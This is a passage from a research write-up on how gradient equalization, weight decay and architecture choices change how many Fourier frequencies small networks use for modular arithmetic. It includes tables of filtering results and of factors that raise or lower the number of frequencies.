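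Equalization mainly changes how strongly weight decay acts on each neuron, because the optimizer, Adam, rescales the gradient and the decay term together. A neuron with a small gradient therefore still takes a full-sized step, which mostly shrinks its weights. Equalization enlarges the small gradients so that decay no longer dominates the step.

Two controls support this explanation. When Sager and colleagues rescaled only the decay term, the effective number of neurons rose to 99% of the layer, as it did with equalization. When they rescaled both the gradients and the decay term, it stayed at 57%, close to the 61% of ordinary training.

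To see which frequencies these networks depend on, they filtered the incoming weights of the first layer. They kept or removed the k strongest of the 15 frequencies, and compared the result with keeping k random ones. Test accuracy, averaged over five seeds, was:

| k | Keep strongest, ordinary | Keep strongest, equalized | Keep random, ordinary | Keep random, equalized | Remove strongest, ordinary | Remove strongest, equalized |
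|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 14% | 10% | 10% | 83% | 91% |
| 4 | 57% | 42% | 21% | 23% | 44% | 73% |
| 6 | 86% | 69% | 40% | 43% | 19% | 46% |
| 8 | 97% | 86% | 58% | 64% | 6% | 23% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% | 76% | 80% | 2% | 10% |
| 12 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 92% | 2% | 3% |

Accuracy depends more on the strongest frequencies than on the others in both networks, but the dependence is spread more widely in the equalized one. When six frequencies are kept, choosing the strongest instead of random ones improves accuracy by 46 percentage points in the ordinary network and by 26 in the equalized one. If all 15 frequencies mattered equally, the choice would make no difference. The equalized network is slightly less accurate before filtering, at about 97.6%, but that gap is much too small to explain the 20-point difference.

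In a separate test, Sager and colleagues counted how many of the strongest frequencies a network needs to reach 95% of its full accuracy. The average was 6.7 for ordinary training and 9.3 for deep feedback control, a learning rule in which a controller pushes the output towards the target and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. By the same criterion, the equalized network in the table needs about ten.

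These numbers measure how much the network depends on frequencies, not how many survive. Filtering also removes the weak multiples that ReLU produces from a frequency, and losing them can lower accuracy even if they aren't separate key frequencies. Still, the ordinary network clearly depends on some frequencies more than others despite its one-hot inputs. This agrees with McCracken and colleagues' finding that a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies even in networks without an embedding.

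Pruning inside neurons needs to be distinguished from the loss of frequencies across the network, because equalization made individual neurons more concentrated on one frequency while the network as a whole came to depend on more frequencies. A first-layer neuron's strongest frequency contains on average 88% of the Fourier power of its incoming weights under equalization, compared with 67% under ordinary training. Part of this difference may come from the roughly 84 nearly unused neurons under ordinary training, which could lower the average if their weights are still a mixture of frequencies.

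It isn't clear whether ordinary and equalized networks rely on the same frequencies. Sager and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to compare first-layer activity between networks. This similarity score equals 1 when two layers represent the inputs identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. The score was 0.57 between ordinary networks with different seeds, 0.74 between equalized networks, and 0.69 between ordinary and equalized networks.

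If equalized networks use more frequencies, we would expect a higher score among them, because larger sets overlap more by chance. If every network picked its frequencies independently and used them at equal strength, the expected score between the two kinds would be the geometric mean of 0.57 and 0.74, or 0.65. The actual score is only slightly higher, so it is little evidence that the two kinds agree on particular frequencies. This calculation is rough because real networks use frequencies at unequal strengths. Comparing the ranked lists of frequencies from pairs of networks with the same starting weights would give a clearer answer.

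### Effects on the number of frequencies

The factors differ in how much evidence there is for them and in whether researchers changed them separately from other settings:

| Change | Number of frequencies | Evidence | Varied alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger modulus | Rises | Ding and colleagues, MLPs with an embedding; McCracken and colleagues, wider range | Settings fixed in the first sweep, but more training pairs; settings changed in the second |
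| Wider embedding, 16 to 128 entries | Rises | Ding and colleagues | Yes, but starting signals become more equal and starting activity larger |
| More weight decay | Falls | Ding and colleagues | Yes, but survivors at weak settings can include unused frequencies |
| Embedding added to one-hot inputs | Falls sharply | McCracken and colleagues | Yes, but it adds both sharing and another set of weights |
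| Second hidden layer added to a one-hot network | Falls sharply | McCracken and colleagues | Yes |
| Equal gradient size for every neuron | Dependence spreads over more | Sager and colleagues, one-hot inputs, p = 31 | Yes, but it also changes the balance between gradient and decay |
| Dropout instead of weight decay | Rises | Nanda and colleagues, transformers at p = 113 | No, two changes at once |
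| Part of the table hidden | Unknown | He and colleagues show pruning inside neurons only | No, they also specify a weight decay of 2.0 for the split-data run |
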